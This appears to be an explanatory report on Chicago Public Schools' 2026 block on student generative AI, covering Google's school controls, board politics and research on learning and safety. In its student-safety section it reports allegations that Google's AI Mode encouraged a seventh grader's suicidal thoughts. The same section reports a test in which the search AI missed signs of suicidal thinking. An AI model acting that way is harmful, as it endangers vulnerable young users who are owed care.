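# Chicago Public Schools' 2026 block on student access to generative AI

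## Chicago's schools and the Google tools they use

Chicago Public Schools (CPS) blocks its students' accounts from generative AI, which is software such as ChatGPT, Claude or Google's Gemini that writes text or makes images on request. Earlier in 2026 the district dropped a plan to use Gemini in high school classrooms, as Eng reported in *Chicago parents protest Google's AI school policy* (2026). On 3 November Google announced new controls for school accounts, under which students can use Google Search only with its AI features. The district responded on 3 December that it will filter the AI-written summaries out of Google's results, and it has begun to look at other search engines, according to Kelleher's *Parents Push Limits on AI, Screens* (2026).

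### The district and who runs it

CPS had 304,687 students on the twentieth day of the 2026–27 school year, the usual date for the official count. That was 11,537 fewer than a year before, according to WTTW News' *CPS Enrollment Drops by 11K Students* (2026). The district is again the third largest in the United States because Miami-Dade in Florida lost even more students. CPS has shrunk by more than a quarter since 2005–06, when it had 420,925 students. Officials attribute the decline to migration and falling birth rates. Koumpilova (2026), in *Chicago is the country's third largest school district again*, found two high schools with fewer than 40 students each in preliminary figures.

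About 18.4 percent of students, or some 56,000, have an Individualized Education Program, the plan that US schools draw up for a student with a disability. Some of these students may need software that the district wants to block for everyone else. Frederick County's school board made an exception for disability accommodations when it restricted student AI use in October, as TechSpot noted in *Chicago schools tell Google they'd rather lose Search* (2026).

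Macquline King runs the district as superintendent and chief executive. Ed Wagner, the chief information officer, is responsible for its technology, including the filters that limit what students can see online. The Chicago Board of Education, which has 21 members, oversees both and votes on policy.

Staff can change a setting much faster than the board can adopt a policy. In December, Wagner told a board committee that his office would update its filters that night and test them over the following week. Staff are also working on a general AI policy with an association of big-city school districts, but they will have to bring it to the board. Karen Zaccor, a board member, told Eng in November that she was preparing her own resolution on generative AI, screen time and privacy, for the board to consider in the coming months.

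A different board will probably vote on it. The outgoing board has both elected members and mayoral appointees. In November 2026 Chicagoans elected all 21 members for the first time, and the new board takes over in January 2027 with Jessica Biggs as its president.

### School accounts and the administrator's switch

CBS News, in *Chicago Public Schools blocks generative AI on student account*, described the block as one on "student accounts", so it covers only Google accounts that the district creates and controls. Ross (2026), in *How Will Google's New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?*, calls these managed accounts. Ross, an educator who has promoted classroom technology since 1994, stresses the term because Google's new controls apply only to managed accounts.

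The same child may also have a separate personal Google account, set up by the child or a parent. In a 2023 guide for families, Google explained that data from the school account does not carry over to the personal one, even after graduation. Google's consumer terms govern the personal account, and parents can supervise it with Family Link, a parental control app. School administrators decide which services the school account can open, but they have no such power over a personal account that a student uses on a phone at home.

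Signing in to a school account gives the student Google Workspace for Education, Google's package of school software. Its "core services" include Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Classroom, where teachers hand out and collect assignments. A school can consent to these on parents' behalf. Search, YouTube and Maps are "additional services", which a school may turn on for students under 18 only after it has their parents' consent. Schools could therefore already switch Search off in 2023. Google is changing the default and what a school must accept to switch Search on. A district that goes without Search keeps the rest of the package, and Ross notes that Classroom, Docs, Sheets and Drive will keep working.

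The line between core and additional services also affects privacy. In the 2023 guide, Google promised that core services would carry no advertising and that it would not, without permission, use what schools put into them to train the generative AI behind its other products. Search is not a core service, so the training promise may not cover what a student types into it. The guide is also dated, since it calls Gemini by its former name, Bard, and a district would want newer terms before relying on these promises.

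Many schools pair these accounts with Chromebooks, laptops that run Google's operating system. Chromebooks appeal to schools because an administrator can manage all of them from one place, for example by setting every machine to block malicious sites. Schools can also use a web filter, which blocks addresses or removes parts of pages. The district is relying on one to remove the AI summaries.

Google lets administrators allow or prevent a service for a whole district, a school, a class or a single student. Administrators also create the accounts and set age-based permissions. A district that wants to give Gemini to high school students but not younger ones can turn it on for the high schools and leave it off everywhere else. Teachers cannot turn services on or off themselves. Google's help page for Workspace users directs a teacher who wants an extra service to the administrator.

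Administrators in a large district have many such settings to watch, so Google's defaults matter a lot. When Google added a Gemini tab to Classroom, it left the tab on by default for teachers and for students of all ages, except where a school had already turned Gemini in Classroom off for its students. Google is now reversing that default. From 2027, Gemini and other AI tools will be off for K-12 students (kindergarten through the last year of high school) unless an administrator turns them on, as Bhatia reported in *Google will let schools turn off AI* (2026).

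A student's age is a weaker safeguard than it once was. The help page still lists Gemini among the services closed to users under 18, but that list also describes a February 2024 restriction as upcoming. Under the later notice about Classroom, Gemini is open there to students of all ages. For students under 18, SafeSearch, which filters out most explicit results, is still on by default, and they still cannot upload videos or post comments on YouTube.

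The switches work on whole services, and the AI summaries are part of Search, so an administrator can turn Search on or off for a tenth-grade class but can't turn off the summaries alone. A user can type "-ai" after a query to suppress the AI answer for that one search, Eng writes, but Google offers no way to turn the summaries off permanently.

### Gemini, AI Overviews, AI Mode and Guided Learning

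News reports often use "Google's AI" for several tools that students meet in different places. Schools can control the Gemini chatbot and Search separately, so they can refuse the chatbot and keep Search, but they cannot refuse the AI inside Search. The CBS News headline *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools* (2026) could easily make readers think that schools must accept the chatbot to keep Search. One homework question shows how the tools differ: why do muscle cells contain so many mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy?

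The **Gemini app** is Google's chatbot, a separate service from Search. A student who types the question there gets a written answer in a chat window, roughly that muscles use a lot of energy and mitochondria supply it. The student can then have Gemini write the same answer as a paragraph to hand in. Teachers may never see the exchange, but school administrators can see it through Google Vault, Google's archive for compliance records. This includes "temporary" chats, which do not stay in the student's history, according to Google's guide to its 2026 launches (Google, 2026).

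An **AI Overview** is an AI-written summary that appears above the ordinary links in Google Search, whether or not the student wanted AI. In *A big fight over a little box of text*, Altavena (2026) describes the summary for the single word "mitochondria", which shows a diagram and a few key functions and cites Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica. For the muscle question, the summary would probably contain the whole answer, and a student who only wants something to write down has little reason to scroll to the links. Wagner's office is trying to filter out these summaries.

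**AI Mode** is also part of Search, but it replaces the list of links with a conversation. A student can read an answer about muscle cells and then ask why red blood cells have no mitochondria. *5 new ways to level up your learning with Search* (Verma, 2026), a post on Google's blog, promoted Search, including AI Mode, to students as a study tool just as the school year was starting. AI Mode looks a lot like the Gemini app to students, but for administrators it belongs to a different service, so a district could turn Gemini off, leave Search on and still have students chatting with an AI. Based on press reports, Ross expects schools to be able to replace the open-ended chat in Search with Guided Learning, but he advises them to confirm this before planning around it.

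**Guided Learning**, a feature of several Google products, responds to students with questions and hints. A student who asks about muscle cells might get a question back about what a muscle cell does that a skin cell does not, and then a hint about energy. Google's *AI and learning* describes it as an option people can choose in Gemini. Rojas (2026), in *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide*, reported that Google was adding it to Classroom worldwide and starting a pilot in Search at selected US schools. The Japanese technology site HelenTech, in *Google、小中高校の生徒アカウントで Gemini と Google 検索を管理者が許可するまでオフに* (2026), reported that the Search version will work in both AI Mode and AI Overviews.

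In Search, Guided Learning starts when Google's systems detect that a student wants certain kinds of homework help. Google's examples, which Schwartz quotes in *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* (2026), are a student who pastes in a complex physics problem and one who asks for help with a book report. Both are easy to recognize as schoolwork, and the muscle question might be too if a student copied it from a worksheet with its number still attached. But a search for only "mitochondria muscle cells" could come from anyone, so the student may get an AI Overview that contains the answer.

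## How the district came to block generative AI

### What students could use before 2026

Chicago Public Schools set out its first rules for generative AI in its *AI Guidebook* (2024), which has guidance for students, teachers, administrators and technology staff, along with a list of approved tools. The district called the guidebook an "initial approach" to integrating the technology and promised training for staff in 2024–25. At that point, the district expected students to use generative AI under certain conditions.

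Those conditions appear in Chicago Public Schools' *AI Guidance for Students*. Students may use an age-appropriate tool if the district has approved it and their teacher permits it. They must cite the tool and explain how they used it, and failing to do so violates the Student Code of Conduct. The district also suggests uses, such as generating practice questions, getting feedback on a first draft or doing research with Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that gathers and summarizes information. The guidance is undated, so it may differ from what students read in 2024.

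The conditions ruled out most of the well-known chatbots. According to Chicago Public Schools' *AI Tools*, a company must first agree by contract not to store what users type or train its models on it, and approval can take up to 18 months. The companies' own age limits narrow the choice further. The district's *AI General Guidance for All Stakeholders* lists Claude and Microsoft Copilot as closed to anyone under 18. ChatGPT is closed to children under 13 and requires a parent's consent from 13 to 17, and Gemini requires parental consent for students. The district notes that listing a tool does not mean it has approved it.

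On a separate page for teachers, *Student Access to Generative AI*, Chicago Public Schools writes that students "do not currently have direct access to generative AI at school" because the makers of Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT have not built in safeguards that meet the district's standards. This seems inconsistent with the advice to try Gemini Deep Research. Most likely, the student guidance covers what students may do once they have a tool, while the page for teachers covers what the district has given them. Neither page is dated, so they don't establish what a student could open in 2025.

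### The Gemini plan and the trial in three schools

The district had planned to give high school students Gemini chatbots on their Google Classroom accounts in the 2026–27 school year, according to *CPS scraps Google Gemini plan for high schoolers this year* (Eng, 2026). Before that, teachers in three schools tried the chatbot in a program called Gemini Early Adopters.

Chicago Public Schools' *Active Generative AI Pilots* probably describes the same pilot. The district wanted to evaluate Gemini in Google's school software "before considering a District-wide implementation". Neither Eng nor the district's description gives the results or names the schools. Eng mentions only teachers as users. If students took no part, the pilot could show whether Gemini saved teachers time or helped them plan lessons, but little about how teenagers would use a chatbot on their own accounts.

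The district has a set procedure for such pilots. A committee on instructional practice first reviews a school's plan, including the data it will collect and how it will measure success. The committee then divides the pilot into three phases, assesses each one, and at the end makes a recommendation to the AI Steering Committee, according to Chicago Public Schools. If the Gemini trial followed this procedure, there should be a written recommendation.

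Eng reports that the district's AI committees questioned whether the district was ready for the chatbot, but doesn't say what their questions were. They could have concerned teacher training, parental consent or supervision, each of which would call for a different remedy. The district gives teachers a different reason for the block, which is that it doubts Google's safeguards. Training staff could make the district ready, but it wouldn't fix the safeguards, because only Google can change what Gemini does.

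### Was it May or August?

CPS officials say they dropped the plan in May. Teachers learned of it in the week of 17 August, just before students returned on 24 August. Illinois Families for Public Schools, a parent advocacy group, had been campaigning against the rollout since early August, when it began sharing information. On 13 August it gave parents an online tool for writing to the district. The group later welcomed what it called a "rapid reversal" and suggested that it had played a role.

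The two sides had already disagreed publicly that week, in Axios' *School board candidates split on AI use limits* (18 August 2026). Cassie Creswell, the group's executive director, said that CPS was about to put a chatbot on every high school student's Chromebook. Mary Ann Fergus, a district spokesperson, replied that the claims were "inaccurate and highly misleading" and that the district was not installing chatbots for high schoolers.

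If officials decided in May, a campaign that started in August can't have caused the decision. But the May date comes from what officials said in August, and nobody has published minutes, a memo or an email from May confirming it. Fergus's denial doesn't settle the matter either, because she was describing what the district was doing on 18 August. Her statement would have been true whether the district had abandoned the plan in May or the day before she spoke.

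The parent group's case that it influenced the district rests on timing, since teachers heard that the plan was off after the group had campaigned. This is weak evidence, because most teachers are away during the summer and a change to classroom software matters to them when they return, so the news could have reached them in August anyway. Because of the delay, parents spent part of August fighting a plan that, on the district's account, no longer existed. The group used this in its argument to the board on 27 August. In Illinois Families for Public Schools' *Comments at the Aug. 27th Chicago Board of Education meeting*, Jennifer Jones, a member of the group's own board, called the reversal "messy, confusing" and argued that the district needed a single official in charge of student privacy.

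The campaign got the district to publicly deny that it was installing chatbots. Whether the campaign did more depends on when the committees made their recommendation and who acted on it. A dated record from the spring would probably answer both questions.

### An administrative block

The block appears to be an administrative decision. No report mentions a board vote on it, and in November Eng contrasted CPS with New York and Los Angeles, which had enacted moratoriums. In early December staff were still working on a policy to bring to the board. No source names the official who ordered the block or gives the date it took effect.

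The district may have blocked generative AI through separate decisions rather than a single order. Chicago Public Schools says it blocks unapproved generative AI products on its network. That rule could be much older than the dispute over Gemini, so the district could have blocked ChatGPT years before it decided against Gemini. The rule does not cover Gemini, which is an approved product, but the district has kept it from students by not giving them access.

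The district had dropped the Gemini plan by August at the latest, more than two months before Google threatened to withdraw Search. In November, CBS News reported the block on generative AI for student accounts in a story about that threat, so a reader could easily mistake the block for a reply to Google. On 9 November officials told Eng that they had not yet decided how to respond to Google.

The block is administrative, so the district can also lift it without a public vote. Campaigners want a board resolution or policy partly because it would be harder to undo quietly.

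### Whom the block covers

Neither the district nor CBS News says the block is limited to particular grades, so it seems to apply to students from kindergarten through high school. It doesn't remove all AI from lessons. Many elementary schools use Amira, an AI-supported reading tutor that listens to children read aloud. Fergus told Axios that Amira is a supplemental resource and complies with the district's online policies. Illinois Families for Public Schools objects to it, mainly because it records children's voices.

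The district's list of active pilots also includes several smaller trials. One is Parlay, which generates topics and feedback for class discussions. Another uses AI to score students' written science answers and group the students for reteaching. Chicago Public Schools doesn't explain how these pilots fit with the block, though the teacher seems to be the main user in most of them.

Staff may still use any generative AI tool that the district has approved, according to Chicago Public Schools' *AI Guidance for Educators and Staff*. The main ones are Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini Notebook, which answers questions about documents that the user supplies. Staff can also use models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, through Copilot under the district's privacy agreement. An older version of the guidance barred staff from entering confidential data into any generative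 AI tool, but they may now do so if the company has a privacy agreement with the district.

Teachers can also use these tools in lessons, as long as they type the prompts themselves. In one of the district's suggested activities, a teacher sets up Gemini to answer as a historical figure and puts it on the classroom screen. Students call out interview questions, the teacher enters them, and the class discusses the answers. Other suggestions include having students direct the teacher in making an image for a book they are reading. Chicago Public Schools presents these activities as a way to teach students about AI without giving them their own access.

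The district has also left open a way for individual schools to get Gemini. A district document that Eng quotes describes a shift to a "future-readiness model", in which CPS works with individual schools on "potential rollouts tailored to their specific needs". Eng takes this to mean that the district may still activate the chatbot for some students this school year, which Google's school-by-school switches would allow.

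No source gives the criteria for a school to qualify, identifies who would approve a request or names a school that has received Gemini this way. The district tells teachers that parents will be able to opt their children out of generative AI in the classroom, which suggests it expects to give some students access eventually.

### The September bans in New York and Los Angeles

A week after classes began in Chicago, the two US school districts larger than Chicago's announced bans. New York City's ban covers 2-K, its program for two-year-olds, through eighth grade for the 2026–27 school year. It affects more than half a million students, according to ABC7 Chicago's *New York City Public Schools banning AI use through middle school* (2026). Mayor Zohran Mamdani said the city would spend the year studying the technology's effects. High school students are exempt. Schools chancellor Kamar Samuels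 wrote in *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* that they will have limited, guided opportunities to use generative AI for approved purposes.

The Chicago group Illinois Families for Public Schools noted in *NY & LA limit screentime, genAI in schools* that the New York ban also has exceptions for pilot programs in high schools and some products that are already widespread in the lower grades. The coalition that had campaigned for a two-year moratorium there was pleased with the announcement but worried about these exceptions.

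Los Angeles went further. Dale (2026) reported in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that district officials surprised parents and the school board on 1 September by announcing that software now blocked all generative AI tools on students' laptops and tablets. The ban covers preschool through twelfth grade. In November the district also blocked the AI features in Google Search, according to PBS News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026).

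Both announcements were about students. New York had set rules for teachers in March, allowing them to plan lessons with AI but not to assign grades with it (The Star, *In NYC classes, teachers can use AI to plan*, 2026). The September ban probably left those rules in place, since it targeted software that students use.

| District | Grades | Duration | Who decided | Staff use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
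| New York City | 2-K through grade 8 | 2026–27 school year | City and school district leaders | Planning allowed, grading not (March 2026 rules) |
| Los Angeles | Preschool through grade 12 | No end date reported | District officials, to the school board's surprise | Not reported; the block is on student devices |
| Chicago | Student accounts, no grade limit reported | No end date reported | District administration; no board vote reported | Approved tools allowed |

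Chicago's block looks a lot like the one in Los Angeles. In both cities, administrators used technical means to restrict students of all ages, without a board vote on the block. Los Angeles announced a ban, while Chicago described its restriction on a web page for teachers and left open the possibility that individual schools could use Gemini. This probably explains why Eng counted Los Angeles, but not Chicago, among the districts with a moratorium, although much the same chatbots may be blocked for students in both cities.

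### The three-year pledge

Illinois Families for Public Schools wanted the Chicago board to make a formal commitment. In July it asked every candidate in the coming school board election to sign its Pledge to Protect Human-Centered Education. Those who signed promised to support four measures:

- a three-year moratorium on generative AI in the district, to allow time for study and public input;
- a chief privacy officer for the district;
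- limits on screen time in every grade, including a ban on giving each child a device before third grade;
- a ban on collecting biometric data such as voice recordings, with exceptions for students with disabilities.

The moratorium would go well beyond the present block because it would apply to educators as well as students, according to *Should Chicago's school board ban AI for three years?* (Koumpilova, 2026). Teachers would lose Gemini and Copilot and would have to stop the demonstrations the district now recommends. Koumpilova also describes the pledge as eliminating school screen time before third grade, but the group's own wording is narrower. It would allow a class to watch a video together on one screen but would not allow each child to have a tablet.

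By 1 September, 23 of the 45 candidates had signed. Three days later Illinois Families for Public Schools counted 24 of 46, including 13 of the 21 members then on the board. The signers included most of the candidates backed by the Chicago Teachers Union and some with no union affiliation, such as Jessica Biggs and Che "Rhymefest" Smith, according to Axios. There is no report of the union's position on the moratorium or the block. Its candidates' signatures suggest some sympathy, but they don't commit the union, whose members would no longer be able to use AI at work.

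Other candidates refused the pledge. Victor Henderson, who ran for board president, feared that a moratorium would leave students knowing too little about the technology. District officials and others told Koumpilova that the pledge went too far. After the election, Daniel Anello, chief executive of the nonprofit Kids First Chicago, argued in the *Chicago Tribune* for a more nuanced policy and wider consultation (Kelleher, 2026, *What Will Chicago's Lame-Duck School Board Do Next?*).

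The 13 signatures suggested that the outgoing board had enough votes to adopt a moratorium immediately. On 27 August the parent group asked it to do so without waiting for the election, but by early December it had not. Kelleher reported rumors that the board might try to pass a three-year ban before leaving office, but the agendas for its last committee meetings did not include the subject. Its final full meeting is on 17 December. The signatures are therefore an uncertain guide to how members of this board or the next will vote.

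### What the November election changed

Biggs, a former teacher and principal, won the presidency against Henderson and Hilario Dominguez. By Eng's count, at least 11 of the winners had signed the pledge, the smallest possible majority on a board of 21. Those 11 could pass a moratorium without other votes only if all of them kept their promise.

The board's usual split over Mayor Brandon Johnson and the teachers union doesn't help much in predicting the vote. Members who oppose both to varying degrees hold a slim majority on the new board, and eight or nine members are close union allies, according to Kelleher's *Chicago School Board Election Results* (2026). Chalkbeat's *Chicago just voted for its first elected school board* (2026) also found that groups favoring school choice and opposed to the union's influence had backed most of the presumed winners. Even if every close union ally signed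 the pledge, at least two of its 11 signers came from outside that group. One is Biggs, who belongs to the majority that opposes the union.

The pledge's other promises may be harder to keep. Creswell told the board that a chief privacy officer was the only part that needed new money. Amending this year's budget takes a two-thirds majority, or 14 votes, so the 11 signers would need at least three more votes to create the post that way. They could try to include it in next year's budget instead.

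The winners have said little about AI since the election. WTTW News' *Meet the 21 Members of Chicago's First-Ever Fully Elected Board of Education* (2026) lists Biggs's priorities as a multi-year financial plan and public goals for reading and arithmetic in the early grades, with no mention of AI among them. Karen Zaccor, who won re-election, has been more specific and is drafting her resolution with parent groups, including Illinois Families for Public Schools. She has not said publicly whether it will contain the three-year moratorium, or whether teachers would lose their AI tools along with students.

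## The reasons for the block and the evidence for them

### What the district has said

The district has said little publicly about why it blocks students from using generative AI, and the reasons it has given have varied from one occasion to the next. When the Gemini plan became news in August 2026, Eng reported that the district's AI committees had questioned whether CPS was ready for the chatbot. That is a reason to delay access, which is consistent with the district's offer to work with individual schools on later rollouts.

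Chicago Public Schools gives its fullest explanation on the undated web page for teachers. It writes that the "cognitive and socioemotional risks" of student use are "rightfully concerning", and that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have yet to establish guardrails that meet its expectations for "student safety and equitable use". Guardrails are limits built into a product, such as refusing to write an essay or directing a distressed user to a helpline. The district cites no research and does not specify which guardrails are missing, so neither parents nor the companies can tell what would satisfy it.

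The general guidance from Chicago Public Schools gives some idea of the district's concerns. It warns of "over-reliance", both cognitive and social-emotional, and advises students who are worried about their relationship with AI to talk to a trusted adult. The cognitive risk is presumably that students let the software think for them, and the social one that they treat it as a friend. The guidance's warnings about false information and bias apply equally to staff, who may use the tools, so they don't explain why students have less access.

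"Equitable use" could reflect a concern about biased output, which the district's Office of Equity offers to help users recognize and correct, or about some students benefiting more than others. Companies can work on reducing bias, but a block might widen a gap between students because some of them have AI at home.

Chicago Public Schools says it blocks unapproved generative AI products on its network to "protect our District, mitigate risk, and ensure responsible adoption", and it mentions data security and legal complications. These reasons do not apply to Gemini, which the district has approved.

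In November, a spokesperson said the district was looking for ways to "independently suppress" the AI summaries in Google Search (Seminera, 2026, *Google warned school districts about disabling AI mode for its search engine*). The statement gave no reason. On 3 December, Wagner told the board committee when the filters would be ready, but Kelleher does not report him explaining why students should not see the summaries.

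Campaigners have made a much more detailed case, covering learning, safety, accuracy and student data. District officials may agree with some of it but have not publicly adopted it.

### Do students learn less with a chatbot?

The Action Network page *No to Big Tech Bullies in Our Schools*, which advertises the 11 November rally outside Google's Chicago office, argues that instant answers bypass the hard work of "thinking, discovering and creating". Eng cites critics who say that students also get less practice in finding and checking answers.

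Kevin McKee, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, accepts the basic point. He said that companies train AI models by default to do the user's work, but that "students need to do the work themselves in order to learn" (Meltzer, 2026, *Facing a backlash to AI in schools, Google promises changes*). The two sides disagree about whether a different design can solve the problem.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports the best-known experiment on this question, which tested both designs with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for four math sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practiced on a set of problems, and then they took an exam without help.

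The conditions differed only during practice. One group had just their books and notes. Another could use a plain chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT. The third had a tutoring version of the same chatbot, which the researchers had instructed to give hints instead of answers. They also gave it the correct solution to each problem and the mistakes students commonly make.

| Group | Practice grades, compared with no AI | Exam grades without AI, compared with no AI |
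|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48 percent higher | 17 percent lower |
| Tutoring version | 127 percent higher | About the same |

These are relative differences, so a 17 percent drop would take an exam grade of 60 to about 50. The students with the plain chatbot did better in practice and worse on the exam, so a teacher who saw only their practice work would have thought they were learning more than their classmates. The researchers concluded that students had used the chatbot as a crutch.

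The tutoring version avoided most of this harm. Students who used it earned practice grades more than twice as high as those of students who had never used AI, but they did no better on the exam.

The trial covered one school and one subject, and students used the chatbots for only four sessions. The model, GPT-4, came out in March 2023 and often got these problems wrong. A current model would make far fewer mistakes, so students would pick up fewer wrong methods from it. But they would also have less reason to check its answers, and they may learn no more from copying a correct solution than from copying a wrong one. The trial does not show which effect would be larger.

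Other studies broadly agree. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), a review that Stanford's SCALE Initiative published in March, covered more than 800 papers, but only 20 had designs strong enough to show what AI caused. Students did better at math practice, programming and writing while they had the tools, but results were mixed when they had to work without them. The review also found that AI can make work easier and more pleasant but reduce deeper thinking.

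Chris Agnew, one of the review's authors, said in Getting Down to Facts' *Q&A* that some outcomes got worse after the AI was gone. SCALE Initiative's *AI is in nearly every classroom* makes the stronger claim that the gains often disappear and sometimes reverse, citing the OECD's 2026 *Digital Education Outlook*. With so few good studies, it seems safer to call the results mixed.

None of the 20 papers was a high-quality study of K-12 students in the United States. Many of the participants were over 18, and some experiments consisted of a single 20-minute session. The evidence has since improved. Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12: A November 2026 Review*, counted 52 papers, including five new studies of students in American schools. They still advise against applying the findings broadly to US schools and call for more research on which approaches produce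 lasting benefits and for whom. There is no good evidence yet on how having Gemini on their accounts for a whole school year would affect Chicago teenagers.

Much of the larger, more favorable literature that supporters of AI in schools can cite is unreliable. In *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, Barshay (2026) reported on an audit of 39 meta-analyses of AI in education, each of which combined the results of many studies into one estimate and reached a positive conclusion. The auditors found serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed. Combining studies does little to correct a weakness they share. For example, if most of them test students who can still use the AI, the combined estimate will be high whether or not the students learned anything. The audit removes one common reason for believing that AI helps learning, though it doesn't prove that AI harms it.

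The effects also seem to vary with a child's age and the skill the child is developing, according to a Harvard resource described in *Harvard Taps 5,000 Studies to Show How AI Helps or Hinders Learning* (Langreo, 2026). That makes it hard to defend one rule for every grade on the basis of learning alone. New York bases its ban through eighth grade partly on age. Samuels writes that student-facing AI can interfere with the human interaction and hands-on learning that younger children need. This may well be right, but Agnew said there is very little research on AI in preschool and early childhood, so the case for keeping it from the youngest students relies more on caution than on trials.

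### The evidence for Guided Learning

Google's answer to the learning problem is Guided Learning. Google's 3 November announcement, *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026), presents the feature as a way to foster critical thinking. According to Meltzer, Guided Learning will become the default chatbot in Google Classroom.

Google has been more confident about this approach than its published evidence justifies. In June, Brittany Mennuti, the product lead for Google Classroom, wrote in *Building AI tailored for education, with educators in the lead* (2026) that "the results are clear" when teachers actively guide students' use of AI, but gave no results.

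A trial that Google ran with Eedi, a British math platform, offers better evidence. It tested LearnLM, a Google model tuned for teaching, whose methods Google has since built into Gemini. The trial, reported in the two organizations' *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), covered 165 students at five UK secondary schools, who got help from a tutor by text chat. In some sessions, a human tutor wrote the messages. In others, LearnLM drafted them, and a human tutor checked each draft and edited it if necessary before the student saw it. The tutors approved about three-quarters of the drafts with almost no edits.

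Students who had worked with LearnLM solved 66.2 percent of new problems on the next topics, compared with 60.7 percent for those who had only a human tutor. This is encouraging because the comparison was with human tutoring, not a textbook. But the trial was small, and Google helped run it. A trained tutor also checked every message, a safeguard students don't have when they use Guided Learning at home.

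*When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (Langreo, 2026) summarizes a Stanford brief that identified a human tutor's level of involvement as a key factor in whether AI tutoring worked. *Access is Not Enough*, also from Stanford, reports two randomized trials of an AI literacy platform with elementary students. Some students were assigned to use it alone, while others had an adult beside them whose job was to keep them engaged, not to teach. Nearly half of those assigned to work alone never used the platform, despite having school time set aside for it, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week.

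These figures measure use, not learning, but a child who never opens a tutoring program can't benefit from it. Teenagers with homework due the next morning probably do have a strong reason to use AI, but they have an even stronger reason to switch to a chatbot that will just give them the answer.

Mennuti describes a Google control that lets teachers lock students' screens to Guided Learning during class. It requires a paid edition of Google's school software or an add-on, and every student in the class needs a Chromebook. The lock works only during lessons, but most of the concern is about homework.

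Overall, the evidence supports Google's claim that a chatbot that guides students is better for them than one that does their work. Fesler and colleagues reached the same conclusion about tools with guardrails in general. The evidence doesn't yet show that students who use Guided Learning on their own learn more than students who use no AI.

### Student safety

Safety is the only reason that both the district and the campaigners give explicitly. The campaigners' two main pieces of evidence concern the AI features in Google Search, not the Gemini app that the district had planned to give students.

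The first piece of evidence is a test of the AI features in Google Search by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families. When given homework questions, the AI completed them every time, according to a press report quoted by Action Network. It also missed signs that a user was thinking about suicide and gave inaccurate answers. Common Sense Media rated the features an "unacceptable risk".

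The rating covers both doing students' homework, which is bad for learning but not dangerous, and missing signs of suicidal thinking, which could be dangerous, especially on an account that a school has given to a child. How worrying the missed signs are depends on details that the quoted passage omits, including how many conversations the testers tried and how plainly the supposed student expressed distress. Missing even one explicit statement would be alarming, more so than occasionally missing a vague hint, which an adult might also miss.

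The second is a lawsuit, *Emma v. Google*, which a seventh grader's family filed on 5 November 2026, two days after Google announced its new rule for Search. They allege that AI Mode encouraged the girl's suicidal thoughts for months on her school Chromebook and that she suffered an acute psychological crisis as a result. They also accuse Google of quietly introducing its AI into schools. They are suing over product defects, arguing that the product itself was unsafe.

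These are one side's allegations. Action Network, which supports the family, does not include a response from Google in its account or connect the girl to Chicago. The chat records will probably be the most important evidence, because they could show whether the AI encouraged her, failed to direct her to help, or gave appropriate answers that the complaint leaves out. Even with the records, it may be hard to separate the effect of the conversations from that of whatever distress led her to start them. If the family is right, the case would show that this kind of harm can happen on a school device, but not how often it does.

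Google's public replies have mostly been about learning. According to TechSpot, a spokesperson told reporters that the company was working to improve Search for classrooms and testing Guided Learning there. This leaves the safety concern largely unanswered, because improving how a tool teaches doesn't necessarily improve how it responds to a child in crisis.

How much a block protects students is also unclear. The campaigners pointed out in November that AI Mode and the AI summaries were still part of every CPS student's Google account, so blocking chatbots had not removed the features that Common Sense Media tested. A student who can't talk to a chatbot at school can still do so on a phone, where the school has no records and no way to intervene. A block keeps the district from supplying a product it considers unsafe, which is a good reason to have one, but it may do much less to reduce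 the total time students spend with chatbots.

Denver Public Schools (2026) reached a different conclusion about Gemini, which Chicago names among the products that fall short. It blocked ChatGPT for students in January, citing safety and privacy, but kept Gemini as its approved tool because it "follows all of our safety and privacy rules". The two districts may have different standards or may have looked at different things. Without their evaluations, an outsider can't tell whether Chicago is too strict or Denver too lenient.

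### Wrong answers

Eng cites an April 2026 *New York Times* report that found Google's AI summaries were wrong about 10 percent of the time. At that rate, if errors were spread evenly across topics, a student who relied on ten summaries for a report would have about a 65 percent chance of including at least one mistake.

It would be more useful to compare how often students end up with a wrong answer when they see a summary and when they see only links. Ordinary websites contain errors too, and students misread accurate ones. The reported rate may also have changed since April, because Google updates its models often.

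Higher accuracy would not remove the whole problem. People soon learn to check a tool that is wrong half the time, but they may stop checking one that is wrong one time in ten, or one in a hundred. The district tells users to verify an AI's answers from their own knowledge and research, and that asking the AI whether it is correct is not enough. Adults can often do this, but a ninth grader looking something up for the first time has much less knowledge to check the answer against.

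Some critics exaggerate how often chatbots are wrong. Reese Mackey, a junior at Kenwood Academy High School, told the rally that chatbots compile random sources "for a nonsensical answer", TechSpot reported. If nine answers in ten are right, most are not nonsense. Mackey also argued that students are owed lessons and feedback from the people the district hired, which would still apply if the AI were never wrong.

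Altavena raises a related concern, that a ready-made summary might make children less likely to explore the search results, let alone a book. This is a plausible conjecture about habits, but it would take years to test. In 2025 a Google representative defended the summaries to Eng, saying that people find them more helpful and come back to search more often. That shows that users like the summaries, but it doesn't address Altavena's concern, since students could like them precisely because they save effort.

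### Student data

The rally's organizers say that dozens of apps approved for use in CPS share student data with AI models made by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that parents have had no say in it. Illinois Families for Public Schools also wants to know how much student data the district gives to Google, according to Eng.

Chicago Public Schools confirms part of this. It explains that many educational products run on a model licensed from one of these companies, and warns that its contract with the model's maker does not automatically cover those products.

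Google promises that data in its school software is "never used to train AI models", in Mennuti's words. Both sides could be right, because sending data to a model is different from training the model on it. An app that uses AI has to send a student's words to the model to get a reply, even if a contract forbids the company to keep those words or train on them. A promise about training will therefore not satisfy a parent who objects to any sharing.

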